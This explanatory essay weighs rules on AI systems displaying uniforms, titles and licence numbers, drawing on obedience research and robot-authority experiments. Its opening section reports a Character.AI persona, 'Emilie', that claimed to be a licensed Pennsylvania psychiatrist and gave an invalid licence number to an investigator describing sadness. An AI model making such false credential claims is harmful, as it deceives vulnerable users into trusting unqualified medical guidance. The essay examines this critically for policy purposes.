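# Should AI Systems Be Barred from Displaying Authority and Official-Role Markers?

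## What is an authority marker, and how does an AI system come to display one?

An authority marker is a visible, spoken or written sign that its bearer holds an office, a licence or the power to give orders. Examples include police uniforms, judges' titles and doctors' licence numbers. People use these markers to decide whom to obey and believe, because hardly anyone can check a stranger's credentials on the spot. Robots and chatbots can now display them too. Governments have sued over this practice and have also adopted it themselves.

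One of the lawsuits concerns "Emilie", a character on the chatbot platform Character.AI with the description "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." A Pennsylvania state investigator told the chatbot about feeling sad and empty. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), it offered to book an assessment. When the investigator asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number there.

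On 1 May 2026, the day the state filed that complaint, the traffic police of Hangzhou in eastern China put 15 robots on duty at busy intersections. Each is 1.88 metres tall and has a black police cap and a reflective vest, modelled on the officers' uniform, according to EHangzhou's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026). When a rider stops past the line, a robot's loudspeaker broadcasts an instruction to back up.

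No licence stands behind Emilie's number, while a police force stands behind the Hangzhou cap. Should the law forbid either display, or both?

### What counts as a marker

The sociologists Joseph and Alex wrote in 1972 that a uniform "certifies legitimacy". A driver who sees a police cap infers that some organisation has vouched for the wearer, and needs to know nothing else about that person. Many uniforms lack this effect. In a street experiment in *The Social Power of a Uniform*, an experimenter dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stopped passers-by and asked them, for instance, to pick up a paper bag. Compliance (doing what one is asked or told, whatever one believes about the request) was higher for the guard than for the civilian or the milkman. A milkman also wears a uniform, but his job gives him no right to order strangers to do things.

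Some markers signal a state office in the police, the courts or a ministry. Others signal a licensed profession such as medicine, nursing or law, or a private role such as security guard or bank official. These groups differ in who can grant the position and who can take it away. A government appoints and dismisses its ministers, a licensing board admits doctors and strikes them off, and a bank hires its own staff. The same role can fall into different groups in different places. Many jurisdictions license security guards, for example, so a guard's badge there signals a licensed occupation, as a nurse's does.

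The same position can also be displayed through several channels, and a robot or a chatbot could display any combination of position and channel.

| Channel | State office | Licensed profession | Private role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and paint | Police cap, patrol-car colours | White coat, nurse's scrubs | Guard's jacket |
| Badges and seals | Police badge, court seal | Hospital identity badge | Bank logo on a name tag |
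| Titles and letters after a name | "Officer", "Minister" | "Doctor of psychiatry", "MD", "RN" | "Head of security" |
| Numbers | Warrant or badge number | Medical licence number | Staff number |
| Voice and manner | Standard traffic-police gestures | A clinician's intake questions | A bank's scripted identity check |

Urakami and Seaborn (2022), in *Nonverbal cues in human-robot interaction*, point out that designers can make and change a robot's clothing quickly, and they suggest it as an easy way to show the robot's role or affiliation in public. Titles are even easier to add, since they take only a few keystrokes. Licence numbers are the easiest markers to test because a register exists to check them against, so Pennsylvania could say flatly that Emilie's was invalid.

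Voice and manner are harder to classify. The Hangzhou robots perform eight kinds of traffic gesture from a library that meets the standards of China's Ministry of Public Security. Drivers recognize these movements as police signals, so the gestures count as authority markers. A deep voice or an upright stance does not, because neither indicates an official role.

*Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (Chang, Rea and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction, separating authority conferred by a role or an organisation from "authoritative presence", which arises from a robot's behaviour alone. In an online experiment, 942 people watched videos of a robot, some of which showed behaviours meant to create such a presence, including open-ended conversation and irregular delays before replying. Those behaviours raised compliance with the robot's requests even though participants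 rated its authority lower. If that result holds outside a video study, even the strictest rule on markers would leave some of a machine's influence on people in place.

### Looking human, seeming expert and signalling authority

A machine can do any one of these things without the other two. Sophia, a robot made by Hanson Robotics, has what Urakami and Seaborn call "ultra-realistic facial expressions", but a lifelike face is no evidence of knowledge or office. A machine can also seem expert without a face. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed a robot's suggestions more readily when it used the phrasing of an expert than when it only listed facts. A chatbot with no name or title can use the same phrasing.

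A robot can display authority without being mistaken for a person or a specialist. In September 2023, New York City's police department introduced the K5, a security robot from the Californian company Knightscope, to patrol the Times Square subway station. Engadget's *An NYPD security robot will be patrolling the Times Square subway station* noted that it had no arms or legs. Schwach (2023), in *Bots and robbers*, described it as blue and white and like R2-D2, the barrel-shaped robot of the *Star Wars* films. It was still plainly there on police business.

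Seeming expert and signalling authority are easily confused, because doctors do both. Philosophers distinguish theoretical from practical authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a theoretical authority's judgment, such as a doctor's diagnosis, is a reason to believe something, whereas a practical authority's directive is a reason to do something. Most theorists add that a legitimate directive binds because of its source, regardless of its content, as when a driver stops because an officer has raised a hand.

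A medical licence number mostly supports belief, so it is closer to the theoretical kind. A listener can judge a fluent explanation of depression by its content, but relies on the number as a sign that a board has examined the speaker and can punish bad practice. Emilie's talk of depression made it seem expert, but its authority markers were the title and the licence number.

Experiments give a further reason to keep these properties apart, because findings about lifelike faces are weak evidence about the effects of badges. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews earlier research, including one study in which people complied more with a robot guard they perceived as more human-like, and several in which human-likeness made no significant difference. Credibility had no detectable effect on compliance, and the results for authority were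 mixed.

### How a marker reaches a machine

The most direct route is for the body with the authority to put its own marker on the machine. In Hangzhou, the local firm SUPCON Information was the developer, the organisation that builds the robot or model. The traffic police were the deployer, the organisation that puts the system in front of the public, and one of their IT officers also worked on the design.

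A government can also give an AI system an authority marker by announcing it. Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the Albanian state's public services portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of the cabinet, and the Albanian Government lists it as "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence". Rama visibly added only a title. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reports that the minister had the same name, face and voice as the assistant and technically remains a chatbot.

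On Character.AI, authority markers can come from users, who have created more than eighteen million characters there, by the Pennsylvania Department of State's count. Each character has a persona, meaning the character, name and role that someone instructs the chatbot to adopt. The law firm Dechert describes Emilie as one of these user-created characters. Emilie's title was in its public description, so a person chose that marker. The licence number was not in the description, and quite possibly nobody chose it, because the model appears to have generated it mid-conversation after the investigator asked about Pennsylvania.

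This makes blame awkward to assign. When Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a company spokesperson replied that its characters are fictional and created by users, and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers (Michigan Public, *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor*, 2026).

### Displaying authority and exercising it

The Hangzhou robots display police authority but exercise almost none. Their arm signals repeat what the traffic lights show. If a rider ignores three reminders, the system sends a record to a traffic police early warning centre, where a human decides what happens next (Popa, *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, 2026). The robots have no guns and no power to arrest (CP24, *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers*, 2026).

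The reverse is also common. A bank's fraud-detection program that freezes a customer's card exercises a real power and displays nothing.

*Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, a 2021 experiment by Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat of the University of Toronto, used a similar distinction between formal and real authority. Saunderson explained in U of T Engineering News' *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* that formal authority comes from a role, such as boss or teacher, while real authority is control over decisions, often about rewards or punishments. The robot was the experimenter for some of the 32 participants and a helper for others. In both roles it offered money for right answers in one round and threatened deductions for wrong ones in another. An authority marker signals formal authority, and a person who sees one may assume that whoever displays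 it also has real authority.

Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul presidential decrees connected with Diella's appointment. The court rejected the request in October 2026 but stressed that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports. Diella may therefore display a minister's title without having a minister's powers.

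According to the Albanian Government, 36,000 documents from the portal carried Diella's digital seal by September 2025. People accept a sealed document because of the seal, so displaying it partly serves as an official act, whoever made the decision behind the document.

### False and accurate markers

A marker that a system displays is false if no one holds the office, licence or power it signals, as with Emilie's licence number. It is accurate if the body that holds that authority has placed it on the system, as with the Hangzhou cap.

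An officially approved marker can look the same as an unapproved one. CP24 published a photograph of children watching a humanoid robot in police dress at a booth at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. Visitors could not have told from the costume alone whether a police force had approved it.

Diella fits neither definition well. Its ministerial title came from a government, which is the right source for one. But according to Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court found that the disputed provisions had no normative character, and no new ministry came into being. It is unclear who, if anyone, holds the office that the title signals.

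People can mistake a machine for a person even when its marker is accurate. Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026) describes a traffic robot in Shenzhen's Longgang district that wears a standard police uniform and "appears strikingly human from a distance". The robot does traffic-police work, so the uniform is presumably accurate, but a driver may still believe that the robot is a human officer. Emilie's licence number, by contrast, is false even if Character.AI's disclaimers work as the company describes and users know that they are talking to software.

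### Four possible rules

Legislators could choose among four approaches, or combine some of them. A full ban would forbid AI systems to display any authority marker, false or accurate, whoever put it there. A reserved-marker rule would list the markers that only authorised holders may display and apply that list to machines, much as title protection already reserves words such as "nurse" for licensed people. Mandatory disclosure would allow an AI system to display markers only if it also gave a machine-status disclosure, a notice that the user is dealing with an AI system and not a person. Legislators could also add no new rule and rely on existing law on impersonation, unlicensed practice and deception, as far as it can be applied to machines.

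Pennsylvania is already trying the last of these approaches. Its Medical Practice Act forbids anyone except a medical doctor from claiming authority to practise by using a title such as "physician" or "any abbreviation for the foregoing", and the state argues that a chatbot's operator can break that law.

Only a full ban would require removing the Hangzhou cap. A full ban or a reserved-marker rule would make Emilie's licence number unlawful. A disclosure rule alone would let the number stay beneath a notice. Without any new rule, whether the number is lawful depends on how courts read statutes like Pennsylvania's.

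## How much do uniforms and titles change what people do?

The case for any new rule depends partly on how strongly authority markers affect behaviour. In the best-known street experiments, a uniform raised compliance by roughly 20 to 55 percentage points compared with other clothes. In a hospital experiment, a telephone caller whose only authority was a doctor's title got 21 of 22 nurses to start giving an overdose, but in a later version only 2 of 18 did. These studies are old and small, and psychologists still disagree about why people complied. The reasons matter here because some would apply to a machine more easily than others.

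### The guard, the milkman and the civilian

In Leonard Bickman's experiment in *The Social Power of a Uniform* (1974), four men of similar build stopped 153 passing adults on the streets of Brooklyn, New York. According to Bonsor's *Situational Factors Research (OCR GCSE Psychology)*, the civilian wore a sports jacket and tie, the milkman wore white and carried milk bottles, and the guard wore a police-style uniform with a badge and insignia but no gun. Each pedestrian saw one costume and heard one request.

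Two of the requests were small favours. The experimenter told the pedestrian to pick up a paper bag, explaining if necessary that he had a bad back, or to give a dime to a stranger who had no change for a parking meter. The remaining request appealed to a rule. The experimenter told someone waiting at a bus stop to move to the other side of the pole, pointed to a "No standing" sign that really applied to bus drivers, and said that under a new law the bus would not stop otherwise. Vaia's *Bickman Obedience Study*, a set of study notes, gives the percentage who complied:

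| Request | Civilian | Milkman | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a paper bag | 36% | 64% | 82% |
| Give a stranger a dime | 33% | 57% | 89% |
| Move at the bus stop | 20% | 21% | 56% |

Pedestrians complied most often with the guard on every request. They seem to have complied more often with the milkman than with the civilian on the bag and dime requests, but each cell of the table holds only about 17 people on average, so a gap of 28 percentage points is about five pedestrians. The overall difference between milkman and civilian was not statistically significant.

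The guard had the most success when ordering passers-by to give a dime for a stranger's parking. Telling people where to stand may be part of a guard's job, but this order was well outside it, and the badge still made people more likely to comply.

Accounts of this experiment disagree. Put This On's *The Roots And Perception Of Police Uniforms* (2020) puts compliance at 19% for the civilian, 14% for the milkman and 38% for the guard. Those figures cannot be averages of the rates in the table, where the guard's rate is never below 56%. In both versions, people complied with the guard at least twice as often as with the civilian, and that ratio is safer to rely on than any single percentage. Some retellings also turn Bickman's guard into a police officer. *Students Wearing Police Uniforms Exhibit Biased Attention toward Individuals Wearing Hoodies* (2017), for example, describes an experimenter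 "dressed like a police officer".

Bickman then tested whether people obeyed the guard because he was watching them. In another part of Brooklyn, either the guard or the civilian made the dime request to each of 48 adults, then stayed nearby or walked off before the person could act. More people again complied with the guard, and his walking off did not reduce compliance. Bickman inferred that the guard's power most likely came from legitimacy, meaning people's belief that he had a right to tell them what to do.

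That was a weak test of whether being watched matters. With about 12 people for each combination of costume and surveillance, one pedestrian changes a rate by about eight percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The stranger at the parking meter also stayed, so nobody was completely unobserved.

Bickman's own questionnaires did not support the inference either. Students who judged 29 scenarios did not rate the guard as significantly more legitimate than the milkman or the civilian. According to Bonsor, another 189 students, at Smith College, predicted that people would obey the guard less than the pedestrians had.

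### Uniforms compared with expensive clothes

People may defer more to a uniform than to clothes that only signal high status. In Brad Bushman's 1984 experiment, a man dressed as a "bum", a business executive or a firefighter told 150 pedestrians to give change to someone at a parking meter. The NZ Herald reports that 45% complied with the bum, 50% with the executive and 82% with the firefighter.

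In 1988 Bushman repeated the experiment with a woman giving the orders. University of Warwick's *Uniforms* (2014), a student summary of the study, gives compliance rates of 52% when she dressed as a panhandler, 48% as an executive and 72% in a uniform. The uniform's advantage over the panhandler's clothes fell from 37 points in the earlier experiment to 20. The sex of the person giving the orders may not explain the change, because the uniforms also differed. Hers was dark blue and military in style but did not represent any particular organisation, whereas a firefighter's uniform represents a recognisable public job.

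Executive dress raised compliance by five points in one study and lowered it by four in the other. Bushman said the suit conveyed "status authority" and the uniform conveyed "role authority", and only role authority made much difference to compliance. This supports treating authority markers separately from a generally impressive appearance.

Bushman also recorded the reasons people gave for complying. In 1984, those who obeyed the firefighter often said they did it because he told them to, while those who helped the executive or the bum were more likely to say it was the right thing to do. In 1988, however, Bushman classed 62.5% of the reasons for obeying the executive as unquestioned obedience, compared with 72% for the uniform and 27% for the panhandler. The woman's business clothes changed people's explanations without raising their compliance, so the explanations don't reliably show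 why people complied.

### A title over the telephone

Charles Hofling's 1966 experiment tested a title without a uniform, using a caller whom the nurses could hear but not see. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department, and told each of them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug whose label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived, in about ten minutes.

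The nurses had good reason to refuse. They had never met Dr Smith, hospital rules did not allow drug orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. Even so, 21 of the 22 were about to give the drug, a harmless placebo, when a hidden observer stopped them. Only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was.

When Hofling's team interviewed the nurses afterwards, about half of those who had complied said they had not noticed the excessive dose. The rest had assumed a doctor's dose must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused.

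The experiment shows how far people will go for a caller with a title, but not how much the title contributed, because no caller gave the nurses the same instruction without claiming to be a doctor.

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses and ordered an overdose, and only 2 prepared to give it. Unlike in the earlier study, the caller used the name of a real physician the nurses knew, the drug was one they knew (Valium), and they could consult colleagues. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, attributes the lower compliance to the chance to talk to colleagues. That may be right, but the study can't show how much each of the three changes contributed.

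A known doctor's name should be a more convincing marker than a stranger's, yet compliance still fell sharply. Knowing the drug, having someone to ask, or both seems to have mattered more than the title.

### Why people comply

Psychologists offer at least four explanations, which predict different things. One is legitimacy, meaning that people obey because they take the marker as a sign that an organisation has given its bearer a right to direct them. That would account for the guard's advantage over the milkman and for the weak effect of a suit. It explains less well why people gave a stranger a dime for parking when a guard told them to, since no organisation authorises guards to collect parking money for strangers. Perhaps people treat a badge as general permission to give orders, without asking what it covers.

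In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter in a lab coat told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and 65% went on to the highest level. In a variation, someone in ordinary clothes, apparently another participant, gave the orders instead, and Vaia reports that 20% obeyed. Because the variation removed both the lab coat and the experimenter's role, the comparison does not show how much the coat itself mattered.

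Fear of punishment is the obvious alternative explanation. If people obey a guard because he might punish them, they should obey less once he has left, but Bickman found no such drop. Other evidence fits the explanation better. Police1, a news site for police officers, describes an experiment in which drivers committed far fewer turn violations when someone in a police-style uniform stood near the corner. The uniform had no badge and was not that of the local police. Nobody asked the drivers to do anything, so they may well have been thinking about a fine. Hofling's nurses also had reason to expect the doctor to be angry if they refused.

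The experimenter's presence also mattered in Milgram's laboratory. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, covering 740 participants, 43.6% of whom went to the highest shock. The experimenter's legitimacy and distance from the participant both influenced whether people continued. The effect of distance need not come from fear, since someone who has left the room is also easier to ignore or cheat. Still, it makes it risky to conclude from a study of 48 pedestrians in Brooklyn that surveillance is irrelevant.

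Assumed expertise explains almost nothing about why people on the street handed over a dime, since that decision requires no specialist knowledge. It accounts for much more of what happened on the ward, where the nurses who noticed the overdose and went ahead anyway said they had trusted the doctor's judgment. Rank and Jacobson's result is consistent with this, since people who know a drug have less need to rely on someone else's knowledge of it.

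*Social Influence*, Cialdini and Goldstein's 2004 review of compliance research, reports that several researchers think Milgram's experimenter also had expert authority. The review notes that people fall for feigned expertise partly because they rely on mental shortcuts and partly because they think they are hard to fool. Sagarin and colleagues (2002) found that the best protection against advertisements with bogus experts was to show people they had just fallen for one, then teach them simple rules for spotting the next.

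The University of Warwick summary suggests that people obey authority figures automatically, out of habit, because they have learned from birth that obedience is right. The nurses who never noticed the dose fit this account, since they were following a routine in which a doctor phones and a nurse fetches the drug. But habit alone does not explain why 89% of pedestrians gave the guard a dime while only 56% moved for him at the bus stop.

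Later obedience research is also evidence against the idea that people obey authority purely automatically. *Shock Treatment* (2015), a restaging of Milgram's experiments, found that participants both complied with and resisted the authority, depending on how far they identified with the competing sources of influence. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), some participants who had obeyed orders to give shocks said that following an order was normal, while others said that the pain was tolerable or that they did not want to spoil the research. Those who obeyed for the sake of the research were considering its purpose, even if their reasoning was poor.

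The mix of legitimacy, expertise, routine and fear behind compliance most plausibly varies with the setting. Legitimacy probably explains most of the compliance in Bickman's and Bushman's street experiments, expertise and routine explain most of it on Hofling's wards, and fear matters more where whoever displays the marker could impose a penalty. The experiments do not establish the proportions, because none of them varied all four factors.

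### How well the evidence holds up

The samples were small, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but chance probably doesn't explain a uniform effect that appeared in Bickman's study and in both of Bushman's. A more serious weakness is that the experimenters knew what they were wearing. A man wearing a badge may stand straighter and speak more firmly, especially if he knows what the study is meant to show. He also chooses which pedestrians to stop. Part of the uniform effect may therefore come from how the experimenters behaved when in uniform.

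The street requests were also trivial. Giving away a dime costs little, and refusing means an awkward moment with a stranger, so many people might comply just to move on. We can't assume a badge would raise compliance by the same amount when someone asks for a bank password. Hofling's order was serious, but carrying out doctors' orders was part of the nurses' job.

How much the studies' age matters is harder to assess. Bickman worked in one American city in the early 1970s, and Hofling's nurses worked in hospitals without today's electronic orders and pharmacist checks. In *Dressed to Influence*, an undergraduate study modelled on Bickman's and Bushman's, Damon found that participants followed directions more accurately when the experimenter dressed casually than professionally, the opposite of what the earlier studies might suggest. Damon suggests that professional dress may have made people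 anxious, or that casual dress has become more acceptable. However, the study tested neat clothes rather than a uniform, and neat clothes had done little to increase compliance in Bushman's study either.

People still defer to authority. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) describes a version of Milgram's procedure in which 36 of 40 participants in one condition pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. In a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, a senior physician working with the researchers gave 48 paediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order, and half followed it. Violato and colleagues reported in 2022 that 21 of 59 health students did not directly challenge a senior anaesthetist who kept failing to insert a breathing tube. Simply Psychology gives both hospital results and treats Delaloye's as the most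 trustworthy evidence on whether clinicians follow a superior's wrong order.

These newer figures show how often people deferred, but none estimates how much a uniform or title adds. The street experiments remain the more direct evidence of that effect. Cialdini and Goldstein observed in 2004 that few obedience studies were experiments that measured what people did, probably because of ethical limits on deceiving and distressing participants.

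Surveys are cheap and harmless, but they are a poor way to fill the gap because they don't measure whether people comply. The City of Irvine (2018) describes research in which the criminologist Rylan Simpson showed people photographs of police officers. They generally saw the officers more favourably in uniform than in street clothes. High-visibility vests also improved their impressions, while batons and sunglasses worsened them. These findings are about impressions, and people are bad at predicting their own compliance. When Hofling's team described the telephone call to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said that they would refuse. People who say that a badge on a robot or a title on a chatbot would not sway them may also be wrong.

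### From people to machines

Bickman's guard, Bushman's firefighter and Hofling's Dr Smith were all fake, so the experiments bear most directly on false markers. They show that people often comply without checking. None compared a real guard with an impostor, but if passers-by cannot tell the two apart, an accurate marker should influence them about as much as a false one. That influence is not necessarily harmful, since a police force that puts a cap on a traffic robot presumably wants drivers to respond to it.

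The dime result gives some reason for caution even when a marker is accurate. If a guard's badge can persuade people to pay for a stranger's parking, a police cap might make people more likely to follow a robot's requests about things other than traffic. The marker could then influence people in matters outside the issuing agency's powers.

How much of the effect survives without a human being in the uniform depends on which explanation is right:

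- If people respond to legitimacy, a machine's badge should work as long as they believe that a real organisation stands behind it.
- If they fear punishment, the badge should work mainly on machines that seem able to record or report them, as the Hangzhou traffic robots can.
- Assumed expertise should help a chatbot that calls itself a doctor more than a robot that wears a guard's jacket.
- If habit is the main cause, the machine may need to resemble the people whom the habit was formed around.

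Of these experiments, Hofling's telephone call is the closest to a chatbot, since the nurses had only words to go on. But they were at work, and they carried out doctors' orders every day. A person who asks a chatbot about feeling sad has no such duty and can close the window. However, that person may know little medicine and have no colleague nearby, while Rank and Jacobson's nurses, who hardly complied at all, had both knowledge and colleagues.

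A list of protected badges and insignia might well have missed the uniform in Bushman's 1988 study, which copied no particular organisation's dress, yet 72% of people obeyed its wearer. A rule that covered only exact copies would leave designers free to dress a robot in a uniform like Bushman's.

Only experiments with robots can show whether a robot in such a uniform would get the same response. Such experiments have at least one advantage over Bickman's, because a robot can play the same recording at the same volume whatever it is wearing.

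## Do people obey a robot because it looks official?

Many people do what a robot tells them, even when they would rather not, but there is very little evidence that they do so because it looks official. Only two small studies appear to have compared a robot in a uniform with the same robot without the uniform. One found no effect on what people said they would do. The other, a student project, found that people gave the uniformed robot higher ratings for obedience. In the best-known experiment on robot authority, putting the robot in charge made it less persuasive.

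### Robots as experimenters and coaches

At the University of Manitoba, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, replaced Milgram's electric shocks with a tedious task. Participants renamed image files by hand, changing .jpg to .png, for up to 80 minutes. Two of the researchers describe the procedure in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). The researchers told participants three times that they could leave whenever they liked. Anyone who tried to stop heard increasingly firm prods, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue", and could leave only by continuing to insist.

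Half of the participants had a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat as their experimenter. The rest had a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. With the actor, 86% of participants worked for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% with the robot. People argued with the Nao and offered it compromises. Some who had kept renaming files for it said afterwards that it might have been broken.

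Some of the robot's authority came from the people running the experiment. A hidden operator controlled it from the next room, and the researchers had told participants that it was highly advanced in artificial intelligence. A passage quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* says that people may have shifted authority from the robot to a person. That would be reasonable, since a university had put the robot in charge. Chang and colleagues argue more generally that robots in experiments like this one have authority because a human researcher gives it to them.

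The man wore a lab coat and the robot did not, so some of the 40-point gap may be due to the coat.

A follow-up study, *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), again found that about half of participants kept obeying a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The team varied the robot's body and how autonomous it seemed, and found no effect of either. They suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has. But the evidence for this is a correlation, and people who have just obeyed a robot may call it authoritative to justify what they did.

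*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) reports a similar pattern with a coach in place of an experimenter. Sixty people searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles, and when they asked to stop, the coach urged them to keep practising. The coach was a woman, a Nao robot or a modified Roomba robot vacuum, either in the room or on a live video link. With a robot coach, people kept practising for up to 11 minutes, but they complied less than with the human. The Nao scores about 46 on a 100-point scale of human-likeness and the Roomba less than 1, yet human-likeness had only a weak effect, as did having the coach in the room. Each combination of coach and setting had only ten people, so the study could not measure weak effects precisely. The researchers found the same pattern in a second sample, from a culture with a strict chain of command.

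These studies show that a robot with a role can get some people to do tedious tasks, whatever its body looks like. In all of them, the laboratory gave the robot its role, and none varied the official signs the robot displayed.

### Robots on guard

A robot guard in a public building is closer to the situation lawmakers would have to consider. In one field experiment, researchers placed a PR2, a large wheeled robot with two arms, in front of an exit on two Sunday afternoons. It told people in a low-pitched voice that the exit was closed and that they should use another one 30 metres away. These people had not signed up for a study, and nobody had told them whose robot it was.

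In one version, the robot held a sign saying that the exit was closed, and 29 of 37 people (78%) took the detour. In the other, it had no sign but raised its torso and spread its arms when people kept coming, and 29 of 48 (60%) took the detour. People didn't obey the looming robot more often, but chance could explain the lower rate, and the missing sign may have mattered more than the arms. A printed notice suggests that whoever runs the building has decided to close the exit.

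The review in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* cites a robot guard study as linking compliance with human-likeness, but the experiment hardly supports that. People who obeyed the robot rated its human-likeness at 2.74 out of 5 on average, and those who refused rated it at 2.55, a difference well within the range of chance. Those who obeyed did not rate the robot as more aggressive than the others did. They reported feeling somewhat safer around it, although that difference was not quite statistically significant.

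The PR2 wore no uniform, and the researchers did not compare it with a human guard or a robot in some other role. So the study shows that most people will walk an extra 30 metres for a robot they have never seen before, but not how many would do so if it looked more or less like a guard.

During the pandemic, *Comply with me* (2021) tested a "COVID-19 Officer Robot" that stood at the entrance to a public building and checked that people were wearing masks and had a green pass, a Covid-19 health certificate. The researchers filmed how people behaved and asked them how authoritative the robot seemed. They also varied its design, and concluded that even minor changes may influence people's attitudes towards officer robots. But a change in attitude need not change what people do, as Bushman's study of women's business clothes showed. People at the entrance also had to follow the Covid rules anyway,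 so someone who put on a mask when the robot checked may have been obeying the rule rather than the robot.

Robots can be poor at getting people to comply when there is no rule that people already accept. Chang and colleagues mention a robot that asked people to keep a safe distance from one another, and people ignored it. In another study they cite, a robot patrolled to stop people helping themselves to food. It had some effect, but about 10% of participants took food even though they knew the robot was watching, and a person sitting there quietly was a better deterrent. If fear of being caught is part of why people obey a uniform, a robot seems to inspire less of that fear than a person does.

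### The robot that did better as a helper

All this suggests that robots have the same kind of authority as people, but less of it. *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* reports Saunderson and Nejat's Toronto experiment, which challenges this idea. Their robot Pepper, a child-sized humanoid, was the experimenter for half of the participants and a helper for the rest.

The participants did memory tasks and puzzles that were hard enough to make advice welcome. They gave an answer, heard a suggestion from Pepper and then gave a final answer. The researchers measured how much the suggestion changed their answers.

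Saunderson and Nejat expected the robot, Pepper, to be more persuasive when it was in charge, as people usually are, but it was less persuasive. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, Pepper was around 60% persuasive with both men and women when it acted as a helper. When it acted as the experimenter, it was around 45% persuasive with women and 25% with men. There were only 16 people in each role, so if the sexes were evenly split, each of these figures rests on about eight people. The drop from helper to experimenter is better supported than the difference between men and women.

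In Saunderson's explanation, people go along with an authority if they accept it as legitimate. For that, they need a sense of shared identity with it, including some shared goals, and enough trust to believe that they can reach those goals together. A student who wants to learn will accept a teacher who wants to teach and seems able to. Pepper had neither the shared identity nor the trust. It was, in Saunderson's words, "a bag of wires and bolts", and most participants were probably meeting a social robot for the first time.

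A rival explanation is that people felt pushed around. In the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, Saunderson also suggested that men in particular may have seen a robot in charge as a threat to their status or autonomy. Both explanations came after the results, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish between them.

Another possible explanation is that the helper had a researcher's backing. Saunderson ran those sessions in person and told participants that Pepper was there to help. When Pepper was the experimenter, it was alone. Participants came in and looked around for a person, and most were visibly uncomfortable for between 30 seconds and two minutes. The experiment may therefore have compared a robot that a researcher had vouched for with one that nobody had. If so, the result fits Bickman's better than it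 first appears to, because a uniform is supposed to show that someone has vouched for its wearer.

Pepper was also more persuasive when it controlled monetary rewards than when it controlled deductions. The researchers relate this to prospect theory, which holds that people tend to play safe when they stand to gain and gamble when they stand to lose. If participants saw the robot's suggestion as the safe choice, they would take it more often in the reward round. But in the University of Toronto's account, the reward round came first. If it always did, participants may have grown tired of the robot's advice by the deduction round. The virtual-reality paper also cites a study with the opposite result, in which a robot got more compliance with coercive language than with offers of reward.

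### Does a puzzle tell us about an order in the street?

An official look makes people obey a robot only to a limited extent. Pepper was trying to change people's minds about which answer was right, which takes what philosophers call theoretical authority. There was little reason for its role as experimenter to help, because running an experiment is no evidence of a good memory. Bickman's guard needed only practical authority, since he wanted pedestrians to pick up the paper bag, not to believe anything about it.

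Participants in the Pepper study had also committed to an answer before they heard the robot's suggestion, so following it meant admitting a mistake, which a pedestrian doesn't have to do when stepping back from the kerb.

Pepper also told people to come in, close the door and sit down, and then took them through a series of tests. Every participant finished the study, so even those who resisted the robot's suggestions followed its instructions, much as many of the Manitoba participants did with the Nao. Popular Science reports that by the end most people in the authority condition had changed answers to match the robot's hints.

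Saunderson also had in mind settings very different from directing traffic. Scientific American's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* gives the example of a care home where a resident refuses a meal or a pill and someone has to spend up to 20 minutes persuading them. A robot that asserts authority in that situation may well do worse than a friendly one, but a traffic robot has only a few seconds and nothing to discuss.

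This makes the experiment more relevant to chatbots that give advice than to robots that direct traffic. Even for chatbots the comparison is imperfect, because the title "doctor" implies medical knowledge, while "experimenter" identifies the person running the session. The title of doctor might therefore help with persuasion even though the role of experimenter did not.

Given the Toronto result, we can't simply assume that Bickman's percentages carry over to machines. How much a uniform would help a robot depends on why Pepper failed. If it failed because nobody had vouched for it, a police cap should help. If it failed because people cannot identify with a machine, the cap should help only a little. If it failed because people resent taking orders from a robot, the cap could make things worse.

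### Other studies of authority point both ways

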